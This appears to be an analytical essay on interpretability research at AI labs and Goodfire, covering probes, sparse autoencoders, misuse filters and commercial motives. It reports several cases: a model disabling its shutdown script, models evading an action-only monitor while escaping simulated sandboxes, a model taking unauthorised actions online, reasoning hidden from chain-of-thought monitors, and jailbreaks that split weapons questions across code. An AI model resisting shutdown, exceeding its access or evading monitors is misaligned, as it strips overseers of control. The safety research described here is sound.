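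However, published cases probably exaggerate how much of the work is about safety, because a hidden objective usually makes a better paper than a batch of badly translated training data. If engineers at the labs use probes every week to fix dull faults, outsiders would hear about very few of them, and the return on debugging would be higher than the public record suggests.

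## Why have the teams turned towards near-term safety work?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating full reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by how little the older approach had achieved. Anthropic's researchers say that current models already misbehave in ways that need explaining, and that other methods of monitoring them may be getting weaker. Both teams' priorities match perceived dangers more closely than sales goals, but researchers under pressure to help their colleagues would have made many of the same choices.

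### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The researchers hoped these would turn any set of activations into recognisable concepts, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. They measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed, and their designs improved on these measures. Smith and colleagues later concluded that these improvements had taught them little. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to represent the model faithfully.

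They learned more from a practical task, which was to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) unlike any in the training examples. The baseline was an ordinary probe, which gives a weight to every number in the activations:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

The rival method used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ

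Here m is in the thousands and k might be 20. The researchers expected the second method to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as a writing style that the harmful ones share. A method that uses only a handful of features that a person can name should be less likely to do this.

In March 2025, the team reported the opposite result. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, so the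 autoencoder was probably discarding information that the probe used.

Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a model. The team cut back its research on them because, Smith and colleagues wrote, the autoencoders did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment. The researchers kept them mainly for exploration.

This was a hard test for sparse autoencoders, because probes do best with plenty of good labelled examples, and harmful requests are easy to collect and label. Good examples of a model deceiving its developers are much scarcer. Anthropic kept working on sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, called them a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Still, probes were cheaper and had done better on a task that a company cares about, and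 DeepMind's interpretability researchers went on to work on probes for its production safeguards.

### DeepMind's case for pragmatism

By December 2025 the team also thought that reverse-engineering a frontier model was still far from possible. When a researcher removes one component of a model to see what it does, others may partly compensate, so the experiment reveals less than it should. The most worrying behaviour also tends to unfold over long chains of thought and many uses of outside tools. The model picks each word partly at random and then reads it back as input, so explaining one pass through the network explains only a small part of the behaviour.

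Smith and colleagues proposed judging research by "proxy tasks" instead. A proxy task is a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. In one example, every item in a training set contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, and the task is to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Two researchers whom the team supervised tried several ideas that failed, then succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. This method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

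The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, a model solving maths problems in a computer terminal was told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind's researchers read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there without examining any activations.

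Smith and colleagues think that mechanistic interpretability researchers have skills worth using on other safety problems, including experience working with activations and testing rival explanations of strange behaviour. They say they don't particularly care whether they keep the field's name. They also searched the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for oddities, and found some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

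Their hurry comes partly from their view of when AGI might arrive. They want research to pay off within about ten years, and they particularly value work that pays off within two to five. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If AGI has a constant chance p of arriving in any given year, research that takes T years will be ready in time with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 15%. An 18-month project then has a 78% chance of finishing in time, a five-year project 44% and a ten-year project 20%. The ten-year project would have to be about four times as valuable as the 18-month one to be an equally good bet. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away would see much less reason to hurry, although Smith and colleagues argue that frequent tests speed up research even on a long timetable.

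### Reasoning that models do not write down

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was doing similar work before his team announced its change. Smith and colleagues used his study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example of pragmatic research, though he relies less on proxy tasks. As they describe it, he follows his curiosity and uses an objective task mainly as a check at the end. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant character, and could then run a practical test of whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak.

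A year later, Lindsey announced that the whole team had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides monitoring for unspoken misalignment, the team now looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour and continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

The monitoring work responds to a weakness in black-box methods. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which helps only if the important reasoning appears there. Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning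 and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything, just as a person who has become good at arithmetic stops writing out the steps. The institute's other experiment, which bears more directly on the danger, told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments). Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Since the models were following instructions, this is evidence that they can do it, but not that they would try without being told to.

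These findings weaken part of DeepMind's argument for simple methods. The researchers could easily explain the shutdown experiment because Gemini's written reasoning showed its confusion. If a future model handled the same conflict without writing out its reasoning, they could still test changes to the prompt, but they would have to guess which ones to try. The institute also cautions that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Lindsey accepts that methods based on activations are not reliable enough to be the main defence, but presents them as a way to catch some of what black-box monitoring misses.

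Anthropic is still improving the tools for this. Its Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's intermediate activations are leading towards, including words it never writes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averaged these tables over many positions in many texts, but some positions were noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into groups, calculated a table for each group and learned how much weight to give each table. The weighting mostly discarded the noisy groups. The new lens more reliably found intermediate concepts that a model had used in its reasoning.

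Real incidents were the other reason for urgency. Anthropic investigated break-ins during security exercises, and in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error could not fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic had already described the two faults it found in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards. It knew about these tendencies but had not prevented the summer's incidents, which is a good argument for studying the causes of such behaviour as well as detecting it.

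### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either well behaved or scheming. He compared full understanding to using a debugger to see what a program is doing, rather than adding print statements to guess at a bug.

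Gao had also helped build the sparse-circuit models that OpenAI published in November 2025. He and his colleagues forced most of each network's weights to be zero during training, rather than trying to untangle an ordinary network afterwards. Each neuron then had only a few connections, and the circuit for a simple task was small enough to follow by hand. But these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Smith and colleagues saw no sign that methods like this would become efficient enough for frontier models.

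Nick Cammarata, who worked with Chris Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at the startup Goodfire, makes the more radical argument that ordinary networks may not need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he says researchers misread the evidence that had convinced them networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *Zoom In* suggested that one image network was hiding a car concept among neurons for dogs and would recover it later in the calculation. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination.

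The essay offers another explanation for neurons that seem to detect several unrelated patterns. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata warns against treating the new figure as precise, since it depends on how strictly one defines a single job and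 how many weak activations one counts.

Image networks give the theory stronger support. Cammarata and colleagues originally found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. With design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main problem.

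Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) highlights the result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' private models, but expects that at least some of the methods will.

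Researchers at Anthropic reached similar conclusions in November 2026. In two posts, they reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, then tested whether neurons were useful for safety. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons from open models without training any additional tool. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

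Understanding most neurons is not enough to understand a model. Suppose 3% of neurons, scattered at random, remain unexplained. A calculation that uses 20 neurons would have a 54% chance of including none of them, but one that uses 100 would have only a 5% chance. Researchers would also have to work out how the neurons combine, and most of the difficulties that DeepMind's team listed, such as self-repair and long chains of thought, would remain. But if Cammarata is right, researchers can study the network directly and skip the stage on which DeepMind spent much of 2024.

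The two camps disagree less about the value of understanding than about how to pursue it. DeepMind's researchers call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and would welcome any complex method that beats simple ones on a real task. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post, objects to that standard because interpretability requires extra work that black-box methods do not, so judging both by the same results may favor whatever gets results fastest over what produces understanding. A new theory often performs badly before it performs well. But DeepMind's team spent months improving measurements that turned out to mean little, and a field that rejects practical tests could do the same for years.

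Reverse engineering already had plenty of researchers when DeepMind's team changed course. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on it full time across companies, universities and nonprofits. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was later particularly interested in Cammarata's reverse-engineering work during the company's talks with Goodfire. That fits the idea of research as an option, since a lab that had neglected the field could still buy its way back in.

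### Is it danger, sales or pressure from colleagues?

A team that wanted to increase sales would probably have moved towards the faults customers complain about, such as invented facts. DeepMind had a promising start on that problem. Researchers supervised by its team had found features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a particular person or thing. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model invent facts or admit ignorance. Yet Smith and colleagues wrote that the work mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration than as progress on invented facts. A commercially minded team would have been unlikely to rank the two benefits in that order.

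The pragmatic approach can also include product work. DeepMind's team encourages projects judged by whether real users or other engineers adopt the result, even if the link to AGI safety is unclear. Probes used in production serve both product and safety purposes.

Anthropic's new priorities also fit the mission motive better than the sales motive. Few customers ask whether a model has misaligned thoughts that it does not write down. Shorter projects are a natural response for people who share Amodei's hope of understanding models before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and who see that the models are advancing faster than that understanding. But a company that sells AI agents also has a strong commercial reason to prevent break-ins. Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the team's tasks, and explaining an embarrassing incident well is good for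 both safety and the company's reputation.

The changes at Anthropic and DeepMind probably had more to do with the models, or the state of the field, than with either company's finances. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, a month before its announcement, but Lindsey says the priorities had shifted over the previous year. DeepMind's team, which has a different owner, had made a similar change. The two decisions were not independent, however, because the researchers know each other's work and discuss it.

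Pressure from inside the companies is harder to rule out. Some outside observers suspect that Anthropic's interpretability researchers are under pressure to help the rest of the company improve its models. There is no public evidence that they were ordered to do so, but the announcements were unlikely to mention such an order. Pressure of this kind would also produce projects that last 6 to 18 months, quick investigations when a model misbehaves and tools that other teams can use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers are hurrying because they think AGI is close or because managers want results before the next budget.

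If pressure from colleagues led to the study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, that pressure probably came from people who shared the safety mission. Colleagues in sales would have had little reason to ask for a study that could only make a model with a perfect score look worse.

A team under strong pressure to be useful would probably also cut basic research first. Anthropic's team has kept some, and introduced the original Jacobian lens itself in 2026. But the improved lens, the safety tests of neurons and the new sparse autoencoders described above all came through the company's Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to work on safety projects with its staff. Fellows may be more likely than staff to publish this kind of work. Or Anthropic may be moving some of its more speculative research to temporary researchers, who cost less than permanent staff, while the permanent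 team works on current models.

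## Has any of it reached products or found paying customers?

One interpretability tool, the probe, now runs inside commercial AI systems. Google DeepMind uses probes to catch people who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has built one into the filter that stops Claude from helping to make weapons. By a rough estimate, Anthropic's probe could save enough in computing costs to pay for the company's whole interpretability team. But probes are the simplest tool in the field, and a lab could have built them without most of the research on features and circuits. Selling interpretability to outsiders is a much smaller business. The startup Goodfire is trying to do so, and most of its known clients build or run their own models.

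### Why reading activations costs so little

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the training, so labs also check conversations as they happen. One way is to have a second language model read everything, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a checker as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of each answer.

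A probe reuses work that the main model has already done. To answer a prompt, the model has to compute activations for every token at every layer, whether or not anyone looks at them. The only extra cost is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. A probe that reads all 46 layers, with 4,096 activations in each, needs

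2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

where the 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per activation. A separate checking model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

This comparison excludes engineering work. Activations differ between models, so a lab has to train a new probe for each model it releases, but it can reuse a checker that reads text with less work.

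### The probes in Gemini

DeepMind's researchers tested their probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because attackers ask many of the same questions as students and security staff.

Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, and a simple probe averages its scores across all the tokens, so a short malicious request in a large body of code barely changes the result. The researchers' preferred design passes the activations through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average score for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. But a longer prompt produces more scores, any of which could cause a false alarm, and one related design wrongly flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

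| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as checker | DeepMind's preferred probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
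| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Combined error score | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The combined score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On that score, the preferred probe came close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The gap would be larger for a developer who gave missed attacks more weight, because the probe missed about twice as many of the disguised and multi-turn attacks as Flash did.

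False alarms get so much weight because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The preferred probe would probably catch it but would also flag about 70 ordinary prompts, so a lab that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly be blocking legitimate customers.

DeepMind had the probe classify the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a language model, Flash. When 8% of prompts went to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that such a pair can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. They also concede that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

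These error rates come from tests rather than live traffic. But the researchers say their findings informed probes that DeepMind has since deployed in the public versions of Gemini.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, found a probe design about as good as the researchers' own. If that works generally, labs will need fewer specialists to build future probes.

### What Anthropic's probe saves

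Anthropic began with filters that read text. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that two such filters, one for prompts and one for answers, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Attackers then found ways past them, for example by scattering a question about weapons across pieces of code and asking the model to put it back together.

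Cunningham and colleagues countered this with a filter that reads the answer alongside the question, but it cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they first used a small language model to screen the traffic, and later used a probe instead.

In the final version, the probe scores every conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. During a month of shadow deployment ending on 1 January 2026, the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to a second filter, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together decided whether to refuse. The system would have refused only 0.05% of requests, clearing about 99 of every 100 conversations the probe had flagged. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the system that guards Sonnet 4.5.

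The dollar figures below are a rough conversion, based on the assumption that the first system adds 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 filters did.

| Filter | Relative computing cost | Cost per $1 billion spent running the model | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | $237 million | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | $356 million | 0.038% |
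| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | $66 million | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | $8 million | 0.050% |

The last two rows are the fairest measure of what the probe added. It cut the cost by about $58 million for every $1 billion spent running the model, and refusals went up slightly. At that rate, the saving would cover the estimated $190 million cost of Anthropic's interpretability team once the company was spending $3.3 billion a year running models behind this filter. If answering customers took 40% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, as in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, the company was spending on it at a rate of about $7 billion a year. Some of that went on models that may not need the filter, but a saving as large as the team's cost is quite plausible.

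The saving depends, however, on the best alternative, which may use less compute than the small language model in the table. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's filters start with a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation is about biology. If a classifier like that needs almost no compute, a lab can get most of the benefit without looking at activations.

The probe may also have made the filter harder to beat, though the headline result is weak evidence for this. People paid to attack the final system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four versions. At the rate for the version without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could be chance. The probe and the language model also tended to make different mistakes, which is better evidence. Combining them stopped more attacks than combining two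 language models did, which suggests that the activations contained useful information that the text filters missed.

### How much the probes owe to the rest of the field

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. The probe in Claude's filter is a better-trained version of theirs. Neither company's probe depends on sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. Anthropic researchers built classifiers from sparse autoencoder features in 2024, but the later filter uses ordinary activations.

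Research on sparse autoencoders helped produce better probes, mostly through the people who did it and the experience they gained, even where the autoencoders themselves proved disappointing. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the design of Anthropic's probe, was first author of one of the 2023 papers that brought sparse autoencoders to language models, and later worked on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. At DeepMind, János Kramár and Arthur Conmy, the probe paper's joint lead authors, had both worked on Gemma Scope. One of the designs they improved came from a 2025 paper in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders made good classifiers.

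But a lab doesn't need a large team to gain this kind of experience. Anthropic's paper lists three people as core contributors to its probe, and at the company's average cost per employee they would cost under $4 million a year together. A lab that only wanted cheap filters could hire a few people like them and rely on basic research published by others. The savings from probes are therefore a good reason to employ some interpretability researchers, but a much weaker reason to employ 50.

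### The audit trail that Anthropic described to businesses

In *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers, Anthropic suggested that interpretability might one day give them finer control over a model's answers and warn them when a model was being deceptive. It might also provide an "audit trail" showing how a model arrived at a particular output, which Anthropic thought would matter most in heavily regulated industries such as financial services. The company admitted that the techniques needed a lot more work before they would be practical.

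There is no public evidence that Anthropic has since sold an audit trail or given customers controls for strengthening and weakening features. The closest it came to offering such controls was Golden Gate Claude, a free demonstration that lasted a day. The probe in the misuse filter does give a kind of warning, but it goes to Anthropic's own system, and a customer might notice only a refusal.

An audit trail is harder to build than a filter. A filter can be wrong about individual cases and still be useful, because a second check can correct its mistakes. But a bank that turns down a mortgage application needs an explanation of that particular decision that will satisfy a regulator. Today's tools explain only part of how a model reached an answer, and natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, which would be a serious flaw in a legal record.

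Banks can also do without interpretability. They can save the documents a model read and the reasons it wrote down, or let a simple scoring formula make the decision and use the language model only for paperwork. The model's written reasons may not be its real ones, but a bank that mainly needs to satisfy a rule may not pay extra to find out. Amodei's hope of selling interpretability to mortgage lenders depends on regulators demanding more than a plausible explanation.

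### What Goodfire's investors expect and what its customers pay

Goodfire is a better test of whether anyone will pay for interpretability, because it has no large language model business to subsidise its research. Many of its staff came from the labs. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, helped found DeepMind's interpretability team, and Nick Cammarata helped start OpenAI's.

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Anthropic took part, and the lead investor, Menlo Ventures, wrote in *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. His remark is close to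 what he says about his own team and fits the mission motive. A stake in a young company is also a financial bet, so Anthropic may have had both motives.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its backers talk mainly about the future, and the reasons two of them gave don't depend on current sales. Menlo argued that AI models will be everywhere and people will not want black boxes governing their lives. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* attributes the firm's investment to "long-term conviction" and to having known the chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years.

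Goodfire charges businesses $1,000 a month for each user of Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers can cost more than $1 million. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual revenue, already a generous multiple, a $1.25 billion valuation requires $62.5 million in revenue a year. To earn that, Goodfire would need about 5,200 Silico users, or more than 60 projects at $1 million each.

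Goodfire does not publish its revenue. When it announced its February funding round in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it was taking on only "a few select design partners", which suggests it did not have 60 large contracts. It named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners, but a partnership can be anything from a large contract to a free collaboration.

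The clearest case of ordinary commercial use is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to find and remove personal details from messages to its AI agents before passing the text to other companies. Rakuten could not train a detector on real customer data, so it needed one that could learn from invented examples and still work on real messages in English and Japanese. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, Goodfire reports that probes built on sparse autoencoder features carried over from invented to real messages much better than other probes did. Goodfire says they cost between a fifteenth and a five-hundredth as much as using a language model, with similar accuracy.

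DeepMind found the opposite on jailbreaks, where sparse autoencoders performed worse on unfamiliar examples. Goodfire's result needs more caution because the company sells the method, and its own staff have discussed on the technology podcast Latent Space why ordinary activations sometimes work better, including for finding personal data. Both results could be right, since the tasks and models differed. If the Rakuten result holds up, it is a product use for one of the field's more ambitious tools, and the best single piece of evidence against the claim that such research has none.

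Goodfire also says that using interpretability during training halved the rate at which one language model made up facts. DeepMind's team had treated that problem mainly as a test of its tools.

Scientific customers care more about the knowledge inside a model than about its behaviour. Prima Mente, which trains AI models on epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active), worked with Goodfire to find out what one of its models had learned. Goodfire says this led to a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Testing a model's outputs can show that it predicts the disease, but a biologist also wants to know which signals it relies on. Full reverse engineering may find its first real market among these customers.

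### OpenAI's interest after the security breaches

The largest sum anyone is known to have discussed for interpretability is the more than $5 billion that OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models think. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (November 2026). OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable another way (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

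The price OpenAI reportedly discussed for Goodfire was at least four times the company's February valuation, and would pay for a team like Anthropic's for about 26 years. Sales are unlikely to explain it, since a price of $5 billion at 20 times revenue would require more than 20,000 users of Silico. OpenAI was more likely interested in the researchers and their tools, and perhaps in keeping them away from rivals. But the figure comes from reported talks, which are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would pay than a completed purchase would be.

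The episode shows that a lab that neglects interpretability may not be able to buy it later. OpenAI wanted to buy, but the owners would not sell. A lab with enough researchers of its own would have been in a stronger position, which adds to the option value of keeping a team before it has an obvious use.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations working inside the company, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to examine the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

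Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, because Goodfire will mainly tell OpenAI's engineers what to fix, while an independent assessor mainly tells outsiders whether a company's models are safe. It is not public whether OpenAI pays for this, or how much. But OpenAI is letting a company that Anthropic helped fund look inside its models, under conflict-of-interest rules, which it would be unlikely to do unless it needed the work.

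### Who is the buyer?

So far the buyers seem to be people who build models more than people who use them, largely because interpretability work requires access to a model's internals. A company that uses Claude or GPT receives only text, not weights or activations, so it could not hire Goodfire to examine the model. Goodfire needs either a model with public weights, such as the Ai2 models whose training data it studied, or permission from the model's owner. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, is aimed at people who train and debug their own models. Rakuten is the main exception among the known cases, but its filter also had to run on a model with accessible activations.

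Frontier labs' customers pay for probes indirectly, as part of the price of an answer. A cheaper filter may lower that price slightly or increase the lab's profit, and few customers will know which.

The labs could sell reports on their own models' activations, but a bank that wanted an independent check would still have to trust its supplier. The labs are also unlikely to sell such services to one another, since OpenAI would probably not let Anthropic's staff read the activations of its next model. Independent firms are better placed to build that business, and the frontier labs would be among their customers. Future sales therefore don't explain well why the labs keep large teams of their own. The strongest commercial reason that the public evidence supports is savings on their own computing.

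## Does it help labs hire researchers and win public trust?

Interpretability probably helps the labs hire, because the field attracts capable young researchers and very few employers can let them look inside a frontier model. There is no good evidence that it wins customers. Businesses that have explained why they chose Anthropic's models cite security, coding and reliability, not interpretability research. Anthropic's broader reputation for safety seems to help it sell to some of them, but the public positions behind that reputation have drawn it into a dispute with the US government.

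### Why did so many researchers choose interpretability?

In October 2024, the LessWrong post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compared interpretability to the American space programme. It speculated that NASA would have had a much smaller budget if rockets had not also mattered to national security. Interpretability was coming to dominate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and the post suggested this was similarly because it might help labs build more capable models.

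Several readers disagreed. One wrote that interpretability had not yet led to any major capabilities advance that wouldn't have happened anyway, and that this might even count against the field when labs decide what to fund. They thought people chose interpretability because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. Another, who had talked to many newcomers, said it was also easier to understand and less strange to explain to an academic.

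Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a commercial motive that did not depend on the research being useful. He argued that interpretability trains people to be ordinary machine learning engineers better than any other kind of alignment research does, so researchers gain skills and a record that can later get them very well-paid jobs. He also thought that Anthropic and Google DeepMind liked to sponsor internships and junior positions in interpretability because they knew how to judge the work and expected some of their hires to end up making models more capable.

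A more sceptical commenter argued that researchers could gain career capital from the research without that being why companies fund it. The commenter doubted that anyone hiring for DeepMind's interpretability team was thinking about future capabilities staff, or that DeepMind supported Neel Nanda's mentoring of junior researchers through MATS for that reason. But they found it plausible that Anthropic had this in mind when it hired interns and junior staff for its interpretability team.

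Habryka conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom. He still thought DeepMind would be much less happy for its employees to spend time mentoring if other machine learning researchers did not respect the results. The sceptic answered that DeepMind gives most of its employees a lot of freedom.

The sceptic also guessed that direct commercial usefulness accounted for less than half of the funding for safety staff at AI companies who aim to prevent an AI takeover. The sceptic based this on personal experience and on what the teams tend to work on, but gave no figures. The guess covers only direct usefulness, so hiring and reputation could still account for much of the rest. The sceptic agreed that companies might have such reasons for encouraging safety work.

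### Is the team a training school for engineers?

Interpretability work teaches useful engineering, since training a sparse autoencoder on a large model is demanding. But another commenter asked whether Habryka had cause and effect reversed. People who already enjoy machine learning engineering may choose interpretability because it involves that work. A lab might then have been able to hire the same people as ordinary engineers, so the interpretability team helps the lab hire them only if they would have turned down the ordinary job.

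The publicly visible career moves of interpretability researchers are mostly to other interpretability work or other safety work. For example, Nick Cammarata joined Goodfire, and Hoagy Cunningham began working on Anthropic's misuse filter. But this sample is biased toward people who kept publishing. Someone who left an interpretability team to improve Claude's coding would be much harder to spot.

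A full interpretability team would be an extremely expensive way to train engineers. Suppose ten of Anthropic's estimated 50 interpretability researchers moved to commercial work every year, which would be a very high rate. At the estimated total cost of $190 million, the company would pay $19 million for each of them, about 16 times the yearly cost of an average employee. It could surely find engineers for less. Training could therefore be a welcome side effect of the team, but it is unlikely to be the reason for it.

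Habryka's argument works better for internships and fellowships. Anthropic's Fellows Program lets the company watch someone do research for months before deciding whether to hire them, which reveals far more than an interview. A fellow needs only a temporary contract and a supervisor's time, and even a small chance of finding an excellent engineer might justify that commitment.

Figures on what fellows do next would help test whether Anthropic uses interpretability to find commercial engineers. If it does, its interpretability fellows should join product or capabilities teams more often than fellows who studied other safety problems. If both groups went into safety research at similar rates, the company would look more like an employer that wants good safety researchers.

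### What draws recruits to a lab?

Anthropic grew from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile of the company (Kahn, 2025). If interpretability had been the deciding factor for one in a hundred of the people who joined in that time, it would have brought in about 21 of them. That is too few to show up in any published figures, but they could contribute a lot if they were exceptional.

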